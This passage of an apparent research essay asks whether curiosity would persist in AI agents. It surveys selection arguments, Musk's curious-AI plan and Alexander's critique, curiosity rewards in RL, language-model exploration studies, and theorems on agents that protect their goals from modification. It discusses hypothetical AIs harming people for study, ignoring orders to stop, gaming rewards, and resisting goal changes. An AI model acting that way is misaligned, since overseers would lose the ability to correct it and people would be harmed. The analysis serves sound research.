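An agent that wanted only to become more intelligent would ignore facts that didn't help it do so. Even if Land is right about which goal wins, then, curiosity could still die out. Jessica Taylor's *The Obliqueness Thesis* takes the more moderate position that an agent's goals don't separate cleanly from its beliefs and so may shift as it becomes more intelligent. That makes it harder to predict whether its goals will stay the same, but it doesn't imply that they move towards curiosity or intelligence.

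A reader objected that intelligence doesn't always win. Ants are very successful because they suit their surroundings, and a world where copying takes almost no resources might favour many simple, fast-changing agents over a few very clever ones. The author replied that ants are not competing to control the future, and that people could change the ants' environment faster than ants could adapt. The reply may be right about control, but it doesn't show that most minds in such a world would be intelligent, let alone curious.

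The essay takes more seriously the possibility that an AI with a narrow goal gains complete control early and then faces no rivals. The author thinks this AI would still need a great deal of intelligence to stay in control, because it would have to watch for new threats and keep its own descendants in line. But the AI could treat all this work as a means to its goal, and there would be no rivals to replace it for doing so. The author accepts that evidence could count against the theory, for example if self-modifying AIs keep protecting arbitrary goals, or if agents with narrow goals regularly beat agents that pursue intelligence.

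### When selection favours the motive itself

Competition rewards what agents do, whatever their reasons. If an agent that calculates the value of information explores just as well as one with a curiosity drive, neither has an advantage. This is the main reply to the argument from selection, but it also implies that competition would not remove a curiosity drive that did not hurt performance. The proportion of curious agents would then depend on the starting population and on chance.

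Small advantages add up, however. Suppose that one agent in a thousand is curious and that curious agents multiply 1 per cent faster than the others in each round. They will make up half the population after about 700 rounds. The case therefore depends on when a drive like curiosity would have even a slight advantage over calculation.

Curiosity could give an agent a competitive advantage where calculating the value of information is slow. Suppose one lead in five is worth 5, the rest are worth nothing, and following any lead takes effort worth 0.5. A curious agent that follows every lead gains an average of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 per lead. An agent that first works out which leads are good and follows only those gains an average of 0.2 × 4.5 = 0.9. But if rivals take half the good leads while it calculates, it gains only 0.45, less than the curious agent. An unthinking habit of following every lead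 would do just as well as curiosity, though, so speed alone does not favour curiosity as a terminal value.

Motives can matter when other agents can see them. Suppose two partners can each make one search. A search uses 3 units of the searcher's resources and produces 4, which the partners split equally. The searcher loses 1 unit overall, so an agent that counts only resources leaves the searching to its partner. An agent that also values a discovery at 1.5 units for its own sake will search.

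| Partners | First agent's resources | Second agent's resources |
|---|---|---|
| Curious and curious | +1 | +1 |
| Curious and calculating | −1 | +2 |
| Calculating and calculating | 0 | 0 |

Competition can favor curiosity if agents can see each other's motives, because curious agents can then choose one another as partners and do better than pairs of calculating agents. A calculating agent would not benefit from acting curious, since possible partners would see what it actually wants. When motives are hidden, calculating agents exploit curious ones, and competition works against curiosity.

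Millidge thinks AIs may well be able to read each other's minds, but concludes that if nobody can cheat, many of the values that guard against cheating will disappear. In the example, two calculating agents would also gain 1 each if they could bind themselves to search. Two that met repeatedly and refused to work with anyone who had shirked could gain the same. Being able to see a partner's motives therefore favours a curiosity drive only where agents have no easier way to make sure the partner does its share.

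### Musk's maximally curious AI

Designers could put curiosity into AIs even if competition did not favour it. Elon Musk proposed this when launching the AI company xAI in July 2023. Fortune (2023) quotes Musk as saying that the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking", and xAI's *Our Mission* gives the company's purpose as understanding the universe. Musk argued that such an AI would favour humanity because a world with people is more interesting than one without them, just as Earth is more interesting than Mars. He preferred this to programming morality into an AI, because somebody would have to decide whose morality to program.

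In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Musk added that an AI cannot understand the universe unless it is curious and continues to exist, so it should want intelligence to last and spread. He said it should also want to see what becomes of humanity. Patel objected that people try to understand the universe too, but they don't help chimpanzees expand. Musk answered that people could have exterminated chimpanzees but had set up protected areas for them instead.

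Patel then asked why the AI would not prefer to turn the Earth into something more interesting. Musk replied that eliminating humanity would give the AI only a tiny number of extra robots, all much the same, and it would lose the chance to see how humanity developed. This is the strongest part of Musk's case, because the Earth catches only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. An AI that had spread through the solar system would give up very little by leaving the planet alone, so even a slight interest in people might be enough to make it do so. But the argument assumes that the AI could not learn more by using the Earth differently, and that keeping people alive is the best way to learn about them.

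Musk told Patel that these were probabilities rather than certainties, and planned to remind Grok, xAI's model, not to forget to expand human consciousness. That reminder would give Grok a second goal that curiosity alone might not supply. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* (2026) that Musk did not seem very concerned about whether humans survive, so long as the AIs are conscious and intelligent.

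Musk repeated the proposal to the biographer Walter Isaacson in October 2026. According to the Chinese-language account in TMTPost's *马斯克最新访谈*, Musk said that a curious AI would want to support humanity and watch how it develops. But in the same interview he said that an AI far more intelligent than people would probably not care about them, and might leave them alone as people leave chimpanzees in the forest. The two claims are hard to reconcile unless the AI wanted to observe people without caring what happened to them.

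SpaceX, which now develops Grok, focuses more on truth than on people in its formal language. In its 2026 share prospectus, it calls Grok a truth-seeking model and defines truth seeking as the relentless pursuit of what is objectively true, based on evidence and logic. An AI that studied only stars could fully meet this definition.

### Interesting to study, or worth keeping

Scott Alexander replied to Musk's original proposal in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023). He argued that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but their curiosity is seldom good for the flies. A curious AI might find human suffering more interesting than human happiness, or make half of humanity suffer as a control group. It might also lose interest in human happiness after studying it. Scientists have occasionally built colonies of happy, healthy rats to see what would happen, then returned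 to less pleasant experiments once they found out.

Alexander also doubted that a curious AI would need living people. It might dissect a few thousand, learn the basic principles and then run simulations, perhaps very crude ones if those took fewer resources. This directly answers Musk's point that the AI would gain little by eliminating humanity. A curious AI would seek information about people, and it may be able to get that without leaving their society intact. After a thousand years of studying humans, it might expect to learn more from a newly designed species of intelligent lizards.

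The AI might not share people's sense of what is interesting. People tend to be far more curious about gossip than about the electrons in a carbon atom, though the electrons matter much more to how the world works. Alexander imagines an AI that decides the most complex thing about humans is how their fingerprints form. It might grow a trillion fingers in vats and feed people sludge because it found nothing worth learning in their food.

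Someone who wanted an AI to have the right kind of curiosity would also have to train it in. Alexander argues that reinforcement learning can reward curious-looking behaviour but cannot ensure which goal the AI learns from it. Suppose an AI explores jungles and sends probes to distant moons, just as its trainers hoped. It might have learned to want complete knowledge of every atom in the solar system, and could eventually destroy the solar system so that there was nothing left to be ignorant about. Or it might have learned to be curious only about things that already exist, and so forbid people from having children because they would make the world more complicated.

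These examples are deliberately extreme, and Alexander says developers have the same difficulty giving an AI any other goal. But he thinks Musk's plan makes mistakes harder to correct. Developers can tell an AI that follows orders to become curious, then tell it to stop if it starts dissecting people, but an AI whose first goal is curiosity has no reason to obey the order to stop.

### Curiosity as a character trait

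A developer can also train curiosity as one trait among many. *Claude's Character* (2024) describes how the AI company Anthropic did this with its model Claude. The model wrote messages that a user might send, produced several replies to each, and ranked the replies by how well they fitted a list of desired traits, which included curiosity, open-mindedness and thoughtfulness. Anthropic then used the rankings to train the model further. Its constitution for Claude, a January 2026 document about the character and values it hopes the model will have, also lists curiosity, along with traits such as warmth, directness and courage.

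This avoids one of the main problems with Musk's proposal because, under the constitution, the AI is meant to care about people separately from its curiosity, and to give priority to safety and ethics. An AI that cared about people directly would have a reason not to experiment on them, however interesting the results might be.

Such training gives curiosity a good chance of lasting in AI products, at least while developers and their customers like it. If users prefer a model that asks good questions and takes an interest in their problems, companies will compete to offer one. But the training rewards replies that fit the description of a curious character, and a model could learn to write them without being willing to give up anything else it wants in order to find something out. Trained curiosity could therefore be a terminal value, a habit of conversation, or something in between, and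 the developer's description of the trait isn't enough to tell which.

### An agent that wants only knowledge

Laurent Orseau, Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter worked out mathematically what an agent would do if knowledge were its only goal. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (2013), they gave an ideal agent a set of hypotheses about how its world works, with a probability for each. The agent values an observation x by how far it moves these probabilities:

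information gained from x = Σ P(h | x) · log₂ [P(h | x) / P(h)]

Here P(h) is the probability of hypothesis h before the observation, P(h | x) is its probability afterwards, and the sum is over all the hypotheses. The agent chooses the actions it expects to bring the most information in the long run. Orseau and colleagues proved that it learns to predict even the results of actions it does not take. They also showed that it avoids traps it could never escape, which fits Musk's point that an AI has to go on existing to understand anything.

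This agent places no value on noise that teaches it nothing. If it is certain that a coin is fair, another toss teaches it nothing about how the coin works, so the toss is worth 0 bits. If it thinks the coin is equally likely to be fair or to have two heads, the first toss is worth about 0.31 bits on average, and it expects to have only about 0.006 bits left to learn after ten tosses. Such an agent would not fill the universe with random noise, which was another of Alexander's worries about badly defined curiosity.

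But the same arithmetic shows why the agent couldn't be relied on to protect what it studied. With a thousand equally likely hypotheses, it can expect to gain at most about ten bits in total, however long it observes, and its interest in each question shrinks as it learns the answer. It would keep people alive only while it expected to learn more that way than by doing something else, and harm to them would affect its decisions only where it changed what the agent could learn.

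Yudkowsky made a related objection to Schmidhuber's reward for compressing observations, which Schmidhuber had used to explain much of what people enjoy in science and art. Yudkowsky pointed out that an agent that really maximized this reward could get it much more easily by building a device that produced encrypted streams of data and then revealed the key.

Suppose the device encrypts a million zeros with a 256-bit key that the agent does not know. The result looks random, so the agent needs about a million bits to store it. When the device reveals the key, the agent can replace the whole stream with the key and a short program for rebuilding it. If the program takes 10,000 bits, the agent saves about 990,000 bits and receives a reward of that size. The agent can then repeat the process with a new key. Although the agent learns only arbitrary keys, scientific discoveries are unlikely to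 provide such large rewards so reliably.

A reward for information gain would be less vulnerable to this trick, since the key contains at most 256 bits of information. That makes it a better measure of learning, but it still gives the agent no reason to care about the people it learns from. An AI could therefore stay curious for as long as it existed without doing people any good. An AI that cared about people could protect them even if it never wanted to know anything for its own sake. Competition and design might each make curiosity last, but whether it would benefit people depends on what else the AI wants.

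## Do trained AI systems explore without a curiosity reward?

If exploration is only a means to an end, an agent trained purely to earn reward should learn to explore when doing so increases its reward, and only then. If exploration needs its own drive, the same agent should get stuck whenever it has to find something out first. Experiments on programs that play simple games, and more recently on language models, are relevant to both predictions. They provide good evidence about when trained systems explore, but much weaker evidence about why.

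### Learning to explore from task reward

Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, fine-tuned a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, on tasks that repeat. In one task, the model chooses among three levers, each of which pays out with a fixed but unknown probability. After every pull, new levers replace the old ones with probability 1/n, so a set lasts n pulls on average. The model reads a record of its recent actions and rewards, predicts each lever's reward, and pulls the lever with the highest prediction. It gets no bonus for novelty or information.

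They compared the model with two standard methods. Epsilon-greedy usually pulls the best lever found so far and occasionally pulls a random one. Thompson sampling is the posterior sampling that Branwen suggested for a population, applied to a single agent. It randomly draws a plausible payout rate for each lever and pulls the lever with the highest draw. Suppose one lever has paid out 6 times in 10, another is untried, and every payout rate was equally likely at the start. The average estimate is then 0.58 for the familiar lever and 0.5 for the new one. On the next pull, a program that picks the highest average will choose the familiar lever, but Thompson sampling has a 42 per cent chance of trying the new one.

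In the results, 0 is the score of random choice and 1 is the score of an oracle that knows the best lever:

| Average pulls per set of levers | Fine-tuned model | Thompson sampling | Epsilon-greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.704 | 0.614 | 0.499 |
| 10 | 0.509 | 0.339 | 0.354 |
| 3 | 0.325 | 0.092 | 0.147 |
| 1 | 0.043 | −0.066 | −0.083 |

The model beat both methods, which are designed to do well in the long run and so leave room for improvement over a short one. It also needed enough memory. It still scored 0.547 with room for 64 tokens (pieces of text), but with room for only 32 it scored −0.052, no better than chance.

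The other task was a small grid on which the model had to reach a goal without falling into holes, and it earned more the faster it got there. It scored 0.670 when it got an average of 30 attempts at each map and −0.050 when it got only one. In its first few attempts on a map it visited many different squares, and later it kept mostly to routes that led to the goal. In some runs, though, it never found the goal, and in others it spent most of its time walking into walls.

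These results support the prediction that agents learn to explore when exploring increases their reward. They are much weaker evidence about whether agents stop exploring when it doesn't. When the levers change after every pull, no strategy can beat random choice, so a model that kept exploring pointlessly would also score about 0. Because the levers changed at random, the model also never knew that a pull was the last before a change, which is when a curious agent would choose differently from one that calculates the value of information.

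### Exploring without credit for the future

Rentschler and Roberts had expected the model to also need credit for rewards in later episodes (an episode is one pull of a lever or one attempt at the grid), since that is when the benefits of exploration come. To test this, they trained a version to predict only the reward of the current episode. On the grid, the score fell from 0.670 to 0.408, but with the levers this version did about as well as the original.

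Rentschler and Roberts propose that the model's predictions vary erratically with the details of the record it has just read. When the model has little evidence, this variation is enough to change which lever looks best, so its choices resemble the random draws of Thompson sampling. Its choices did vary a lot at first and became more consistent as results came in. On the grid, a useful detour takes several moves, and the reward for it may not come until a later attempt. Values that far ahead are harder to predict, so accidental variation is a poor substitute for training that gives credit for the detour. They have no proof that this is what happens inside the model.

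If this explanation is right, the version without credit for the future explored because its unsteady estimates made it try things. That fits neither side of the argument, since it neither liked discovery nor estimated what information was worth. The version with full credit may have learned something closer to a calculation, but the two versions' scores on the lever task are too similar to show whether it did.

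Rentschler and Roberts collected all the training data beforehand with a program that chose its actions at random, and they filled the model's memory with the results of random actions before each test. The model therefore learned from exploration that its designers had arranged. The study shows that a learner can acquire an exploring strategy without a curiosity reward, but not that learning can start without built-in exploration. A model that had gathered its own data by always taking the action it rated highest might never have seen the results that taught it to explore.

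### Games with rare rewards

Learning is hardest to start when rewards are rare, and curiosity rewards had their clearest successes in those cases. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) placed programs in a maze of nine rooms with a single reward in the room furthest from the start. Programs that received only this reward never found it, so they had nothing to learn from. Programs that also received a curiosity reward for failing to predict the results of their actions usually learned to reach the goal every time.

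Burda and colleagues also trained programs on curiosity alone in 54 environments, including 48 Atari video games. With one version of the reward, the programs scored more points than random play in 75 per cent of the Atari games, although they weren't trained on points. In a few games, the curious programs did worse than random play. In Breakout, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, the pattern of bricks becomes harder to predict as more disappear, so the program was rewarded for clearing them. Running out of lives restored a layout it could already predict, so it also learned to stay alive. Burda and colleagues suspected that curiosity works well in games because designers lead players from one new thing to the next.

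Montezuma's Revenge was the best-known hard case for exploration, since its rewards can be hundreds of steps apart even for a perfect player. The best earlier methods without human demonstrations or access to the game's internal state had found about half of the first level's 24 rooms. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) reported a program that often found 22. One of their programs found 21 with curiosity as its only reward.

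In games like these, a curiosity reward greatly helps a program that would otherwise act almost at random, as it helped the simulated birds foraging for worms. None of the programs estimated the value of information, so the games don't compare a curiosity drive with that calculation. The programs explored because their designers made discovery rewarding in itself.

### Drawn to noise

Schmidhuber had recognized by 1991 that a reward for prediction errors never runs out where the errors are due to chance. A program with this reward might therefore watch random static on a television indefinitely. Burda and colleagues tested this "noisy TV" problem by adding a television to their maze and giving the program an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although some programs eventually reached the goal consistently.

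The random network distillation paper separates several causes of prediction error. A program may have seen too few similar examples, which is a good reason to explore. But the outcome may also be random, the program's model may be too simple or lack necessary information, or training may have failed to find the best predictor. To avoid errors caused by random outcomes, Burda and colleagues had the program predict a second neural network's output for the current picture. They set that network's internal numbers at random, never changed them, and rewarded the program for its prediction errors. The same picture always gives the same output, so the errors shrink as pictures become familiar.

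This is only a partial fix, because a picture made of random elements may never become familiar. In *Never Give Up*, Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020) built a maze whose walls changed colour at random at every step, so the program was unlikely to see the same scene twice. They trained a network to work out from two successive views which action the program had taken, which taught it to ignore colours that no action affected. But that filter does not remove a television that the program controls, and when Burda and colleagues used the same kind of filter in their maze, the television still slowed learning.

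The problem also affects curiosity rewards other than prediction error. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, describe a machine with an alarm that may ring once after an unknown delay or may never ring. When the machine starts, the agent can either inspect it to learn whether the alarm will ever ring or switch on a display of random digits and colours, but not both. The display follows known rules, so the agent can learn nothing from it. They proved that several standard curiosity rewards nevertheless favour the display, including rewards for surprise, for rarely seen observations, and for having control over what happens next.

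The reward for rare observations gives the agent 1/√(N + 1) for an observation it has already made N times. The display spreads its observations over four labels, while with inspection nearly all observations have the same label. Over 64 observations, the total reward is about 24 for the display and at most about 16 for inspection. Viteri and colleagues proved that an agent maximizing this reward skips the inspection whenever it plans over 64 or more observations.

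A reward for total information gained, without discounting the future, avoids this fault when the agent considers a finite number of possible worlds and gives each some probability. The agent would still inspect the alarm even if it had no use for the answer. These are theorems about perfect maximizers, and a trained program might do better or worse. But the drives do differ from the calculation, since an agent that calculated the value of information would ignore the display and inspect the alarm only if the answer could affect one of its choices.

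### Learning with the reward, acting without it

A curiosity reward can also distract a program that already has enough task reward to learn from. Chen, Hong and colleagues found in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (2022) that the same curiosity reward helped greatly in the game Montezuma's Revenge but did substantial harm in James Bond. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to use curiosity during learning without keeping it afterwards.

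Badia and colleagues trained one network to learn many policies, or ways of playing, at once, with weights on novelty ranging from zero to a maximum. The policies with high weights find distant parts of the game, and the zero-weight policy learns from what they find. The network uses the zero-weight policy to play for points. The researchers trained it this way because their novelty reward never fades. A single policy trained on that reward would mix novelty and points in its estimate of how good each action is, so its exploring "cannot be easily turned off". Their program averaged 8,400 points in Pitfall!, where no earlier program had scored at all without human demonstrations or hand-designed features.

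*Agent57* (2020) added a controller that adjusts the weight on novelty during training. According to *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022), the controller selects players based on their recent scores. The resulting program was the first of its kind to beat the human benchmark on all 57 games in the standard Atari set.

Chen and colleagues instead trained one player on points alone and another on points plus curiosity, and required the curious player to earn at least as many points as the other. Training gives points more weight relative to curiosity when the curious player falls behind, and less when it gets ahead. This method matched the better of the two approaches in both Montezuma's Revenge and James Bond, and they report consistent gains across 61 games.

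In *Agent57* and in the method of Chen and colleagues, the points a program earns determine how much curiosity it uses, much as in the two-part agent that Bratman and colleagues built. *Never Give Up* instead trains players with a fixed set of weights on novelty and uses the zero-weight player to play for points. So curiosity can help a capable player during training and then be removed. But the designers chose these arrangements, and none of the players gave up curiosity on its own. The zero-weight player in *Never Give Up* never had the drive, though it learned alongside players that did.

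### Do language-model agents explore enough?

Agents built on language models start with much knowledge from text, so they don't need to explore at random before they find their first reward. The same knowledge can lead them to act too soon. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) put agents into three kinds of simulated environment, including a household and a science laboratory, and asked them to learn as much as they could in 100 steps. The researchers had listed facts that a competent explorer should discover, such as which places it could reach and what it could do with each object, and measured the share each agent found. They then gave each agent's notes to a fixed helper model, which attempted tasks in the same environment.

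| Exploring agent | Share of listed facts found | Change in the helper's success rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 28.5% | −2.2 |
| Qwen3-4B after training on task reward | 18.8% | −0.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | +2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5% | +8.6 |

Training purely on task reward made Qwen3-4B, a small open model, explore less, even though exploration would have improved its results. When Ye and colleagues added one round of rewarded exploration for every five rounds of tasks, the model's success rate at the tasks rose from 73.9 to 77.2 per cent. It rose to 79.5 per cent when the model also had a separate stage for exploring before the tasks, while the model trained only on tasks gained nothing from such a stage. The drop in exploration would fit the second half of the prediction only if exploration had been useless in the training tasks.

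This may be because tasks in a familiar setting give a model little reason to explore, whereas the levers in Rentschler and Roberts's study repeatedly rewarded exploration. Diagnostics of failed attempts are consistent with this explanation, since the model trained only on tasks mostly repeated actions that did not work (63 per cent of its actions, against 25 per cent with exploration training) and hardly ever sought information. However, the researchers had decided in advance which facts were worth finding, so the reward that corrected this behaviour was not simply a reward for novelty.

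Other studies attribute agents' failures to the same lack of incentive. According to *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026), agents fail to understand their environments mainly because they explore too little and, to a lesser extent, because they fail to recall what they have seen. *Exploratory Memory-Augmented LLM Agent via Hybrid On- and Off-Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that training on task reward stalled in a simulated laboratory because the agent never found an object it needed.

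Language models also have trouble with simple repeated choices. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), agents could delegate work to either of two partners in each of 50 rounds. They tended to settle on one partner within the first few rounds and stay with it, and in many runs they chose the worse one. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) found that models choosing between two levers explored too little, both when rewards were scarce and when one lever was clearly better. Making the models' output more random changed how their behaviour looked but not the underlying strategy.

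These failures count against the idea that an agent will explore sensibly just because exploring would benefit it. They don't show that it needs a curiosity drive, since better estimates of what it doesn't know might also help. They also aren't a fixed limit of language models, since Claude Opus 4.5 found nearly everything on the researchers' lists. It explored because the researchers asked it to, so the result reveals little about whether it wanted to. Its developer also trains curiosity into its character.

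### Curiosity about the user

A curiosity reward can also teach a language model to ask better questions. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, trained a model to teach simulated students who each preferred either stories or hands-on activities. After each exchange, another model estimated the probability of each preference, and the teaching model received extra reward when the probability of the student's actual preference rose.

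The extra reward is γφ(b′) − φ(b), where φ scores how well the teacher knows the student, b and b′ are the teacher's beliefs before and after an exchange, and γ is the discount on future reward. Over a whole conversation the terms cancel, leaving only a starting value that the teacher can't change. The bonus makes the best strategy easier to find, but a theorem from earlier work therefore guarantees that it doesn't change which strategy is best.

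Suppose the probability of the right preference rises from 0.5 to 0.8, then to 0.9, and stays there. With γ at 1, rewarding the increase gives the model 0.3, then 0.1, then nothing for the rest of the conversation. Rewarding the amount by which the probability exceeds 0.5 gives it 0.3, then 0.4 for every further exchange. Wan and colleagues tried both kinds of reward, and models trained on the second learned to prolong their conversations.

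Rewarding certainty, whether or not the guess was right, caused a different problem, because the teacher tried to make the student look like one particular type. In one conversation, it insisted on hands-on activities after the student had asked for stories. The best overall version rewarded increases in the logarithm of the probability assigned to the student's correct type. Another language model, acting as judge, preferred this version to a teacher without the bonus in 74 per cent of comparisons for personalization and 57.5 per cent for general quality.

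An ideal learner would end up asking the same questions with or without such a bonus, because the answers help it teach. A real network might come to value asking for its own sake. Wan and colleagues did not test for this by checking whether the teacher still asked about preferences when it could no longer adapt the lesson.

### Estimating what a question is worth

An agent could also weigh a question before asking it. Lutati (2025), in *The Agent Capability Problem*, proposes that it should choose the action with the most expected information per unit of cost, where the information concerns whether a candidate solution meets the goal. The agent first estimates the total:

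estimated cost = (information needed ÷ information per action) × cost per action

If a quarter of the candidates would solve the task, the agent needs about 0.81 bits of information. If each action yields 0.1 bits and uses 3 units of the agent's budget, the task will take an estimated 24 units, so an agent with a budget of 20 should reconsider it. On one set of puzzles that involved colouring a network of 15 points, a search program using this method took an average of 16.5 steps, compared with 18.1 for a rule of thumb and 39.5 for random search.

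This is closer to the value of information than ordinary curiosity rewards, because it counts only information relevant to the goal. But it leaves out how much reaching the goal is worth. Lutati also tested a language model that had to find the slope of a line from noisy measurements. The formula predicted the minimum number of measurements the model would need, but the model chose them in its own way, so the test is no evidence that language models make such calculations themselves.

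Research tasks give more direct evidence of how well these systems judge information. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing training data or fine-tuning a model. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for every model. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing time on one processor, so every experiment used part of a limited budget to gain information. *TasteVal* compared the models with the best attempt at each problem by any of 24 recruited human experts.

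Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts. If an expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach a certain score, a model with that efficiency would need about 17. Before December 2025, the efficiency of leading models took 14 months to double. Since then, it has doubled about every three months. The quality of their final results has improved more steadily, doubling about every 15 months.

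Some of what the models did looks like estimating the value of an experiment. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking while its experiments ran, it often wrote numerical predictions in advance, along with conditions for abandoning the experiment. In a separate test, models predicted the scores of 1,173 experiments. The best model closed about half the gap between the accuracy of repeating the previous score and the limit set by random variation. This skill matters because an experiment is worth nothing to an agent that can already predict its result. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four problems, both models they tested built their own tests in almost every run, although the models' efficiency fell by about half.

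The models were weaker at checking whether a result was real. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. A taste for novelty would hardly have helped, since repeating an experiment offers little that is new. None of the 540 submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the literature, but neither did any of the experts' submissions.

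*TasteVal* shows that a model can be better than experts at deciding what to find out next when the findings serve a goal. It can't show whether the model enjoys discovery or only calculates the value of information, because every experiment drew on the same budget and counted towards the same score. To find out, researchers would have to offer the model an intriguing experiment whose result could not improve its score, and measure how much computing time it would give up to learn that result.

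## Would an agent remove a curiosity drive it already has?

An agent with a curiosity drive may one day be able to remove it. Yudkowsky and Soares think a capable AI might well do so and calculate the value of information instead. That depends on whether the agent wants new things for their own sake or its attraction to them is only a guess about what will help it get something else.

### Two plans

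Suppose an agent can choose between two plans. Plan A yields 10 units on its main task and 3 units of novelty. Plan B yields 12 units on the task and no novelty. If novelty is a terminal value for the agent, and a unit of it counts as much as a unit on the task, A scores 13 and B scores 12, so the agent chooses A. If it removed its curiosity, it would later care only about the task and choose B. But the agent is still curious when it decides whether to make this change, and it refuses because B scores lower than A by its present values.

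The 3 extra units for plan A could instead be a guess about later benefit, learned because new things have often helped the agent with later tasks. When the agent calculates that benefit, it gets 1. Plan A now scores 11, which makes B the better plan, and the agent drops the guess. It loses nothing it values by doing so, and it expects to do better on its task. Before the calculation, it behaved the same way as the agent that wanted novelty for its own sake.

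An agent would give up even a terminal value for a large enough gain in something else it values. If someone offered the first agent 2 extra units on its task in return for giving up its curiosity, it would expect a total of 14 and accept.

### Why agents protect their goals

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the standard argument for refusing such changes. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), he argued that almost all self-improving systems will protect their utility functions, the rules that assign a number to each outcome. The transcript *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) explains that a change to an agent's own software affects everything it does afterwards. Faster learning would help it forever, but a slight change in its goals could make it act badly forever, by its present standards. For example, a mutation or a malicious suggestion might give an agent that loves books the goal of burning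 them. Omohundro therefore expects agents to study themselves closely before changing anything, and to write out their goals so that later versions keep to them.

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, turned part of this argument into a proof. In Hibbard's model, an agent's policy selects both its next action and the policy it will use after that. The value of a policy π after a history h is:

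value(π, h) = u(h) + γ · value(π′, h followed by a′)

Here u is the present utility function, a′ and π′ are the action and the next policy that π selects, and γ is a discount on the future. The formula averages over what the agent might observe after acting. The agent picks the action and policy with the highest value. Hibbard proved that the agent never changes its policy if it switches only to a strictly better one, the discount is constant, and the environment can neither read nor alter its program.

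The proof is by contradiction. If another policy were strictly better, it would have to choose something better than the agent's own policy would in some later situation. But the agent's own policy already chooses the best option in every situation. In the two-plan example, the curious agent can choose plan B at any time. Removing its curiosity would give it no new options and would only make it choose something it now considers worse.

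This reasoning assumes an agent that finds the best option without effort. A limited agent could gain by simplifying itself if it still made much the same choices.

Hibbard's account also explains why the learned guess gets no such protection. An agent can't use its old predictions to judge whether new ones would be more accurate, so it improves them by checking them against what has happened. The belief that novelty will be worth 3 later is a prediction, so the agent can correct it through ordinary learning without changing its goals.

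### Agents that evaluate changes differently

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, showed that whether an agent would modify itself depends heavily on how it evaluates the change. A "realistic" agent judges the future by its current utility function and foresees how its changed self would behave. An "ignorant" agent also uses its current utility function, but assumes it will keep behaving as it does now, whatever it changes. A "hedonistic" agent judges the future by whatever utility function it will have at the time.

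The two plans show the difference. Suppose the agent can keep its curiosity, remove it, or rewrite its utility function so that every outcome scores 100:

| Agent | Keep curiosity | Remove curiosity | Score everything 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 13 | 12 | 12 or 13 |
| Ignorant | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Hedonistic | 13 | 12 | 100 |

The realistic agent keeps its curiosity. It predicts that if it changed itself to score everything 100, it would no longer care which plan it followed and might follow B. Everitt and colleagues proved that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also act optimally by the original utility function, in the situations the agent actually reaches. Hibbard had shown only that one optimal policy never modifies itself, whereas this result covers every optimal policy. It also applies to agents that want only knowledge, which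 Everitt and colleagues include among their examples.

The ignorant agent sees no difference between the three options. It might delete its curiosity by accident, expecting to keep choosing A, and then choose B instead.

The hedonistic agent would keep its curiosity because it gives higher scores when it is curious. It would gain even more by doubling its liking for novelty, which would raise plan A's score to 16. It would gain the most by scoring everything 100, but then it would have no reason to explore or do its task.

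An AI might also stop exploring if it turns out to want a high reading on an internal curiosity meter, because it could then set the meter directly. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, argue that the makers of such an agent were wrong about its goal, and that the goal itself has not changed.

A trained AI may not be realistic in this sense. Byrnes (2023), in *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI*, imagines a villain threatening to blow up the moon, and argues that someone who loved the moon would not solve the problem by coming to believe that "the moon" was a paper circle taped to the ceiling. A reader replied that people make this kind of mistake all the time.

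Some philosophers deny that rationality requires an agent to protect its goals. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, point out that an agent that abandons a goal doesn't fail to pursue any goal it has. An agent that removes its curiosity hasn't acted against it before the change, and can't do so afterwards because the curiosity is gone. This seems right about an agent that considers only whether its present action serves its present goal in the short run. But a realistic agent treats the change as an action with consequences. While it is still curious, it compares 12 with 13, and removing its curiosity is the worse choice. The objection therefore doesn't refute the theorem, but it shows that the result depends on how the agent plans and doesn't follow from rationality alone.

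### Exploration that is not part of the goal

The same theory predicts that an agent will remove some kinds of curiosity. Designers often make an agent explore by adding a procedure, such as occasional random actions or Thompson sampling, while its utility function measures only how well it does the task. Everitt and colleagues note that these procedures typically lower expected utility, so a realistic agent may modify itself to stop exploring.

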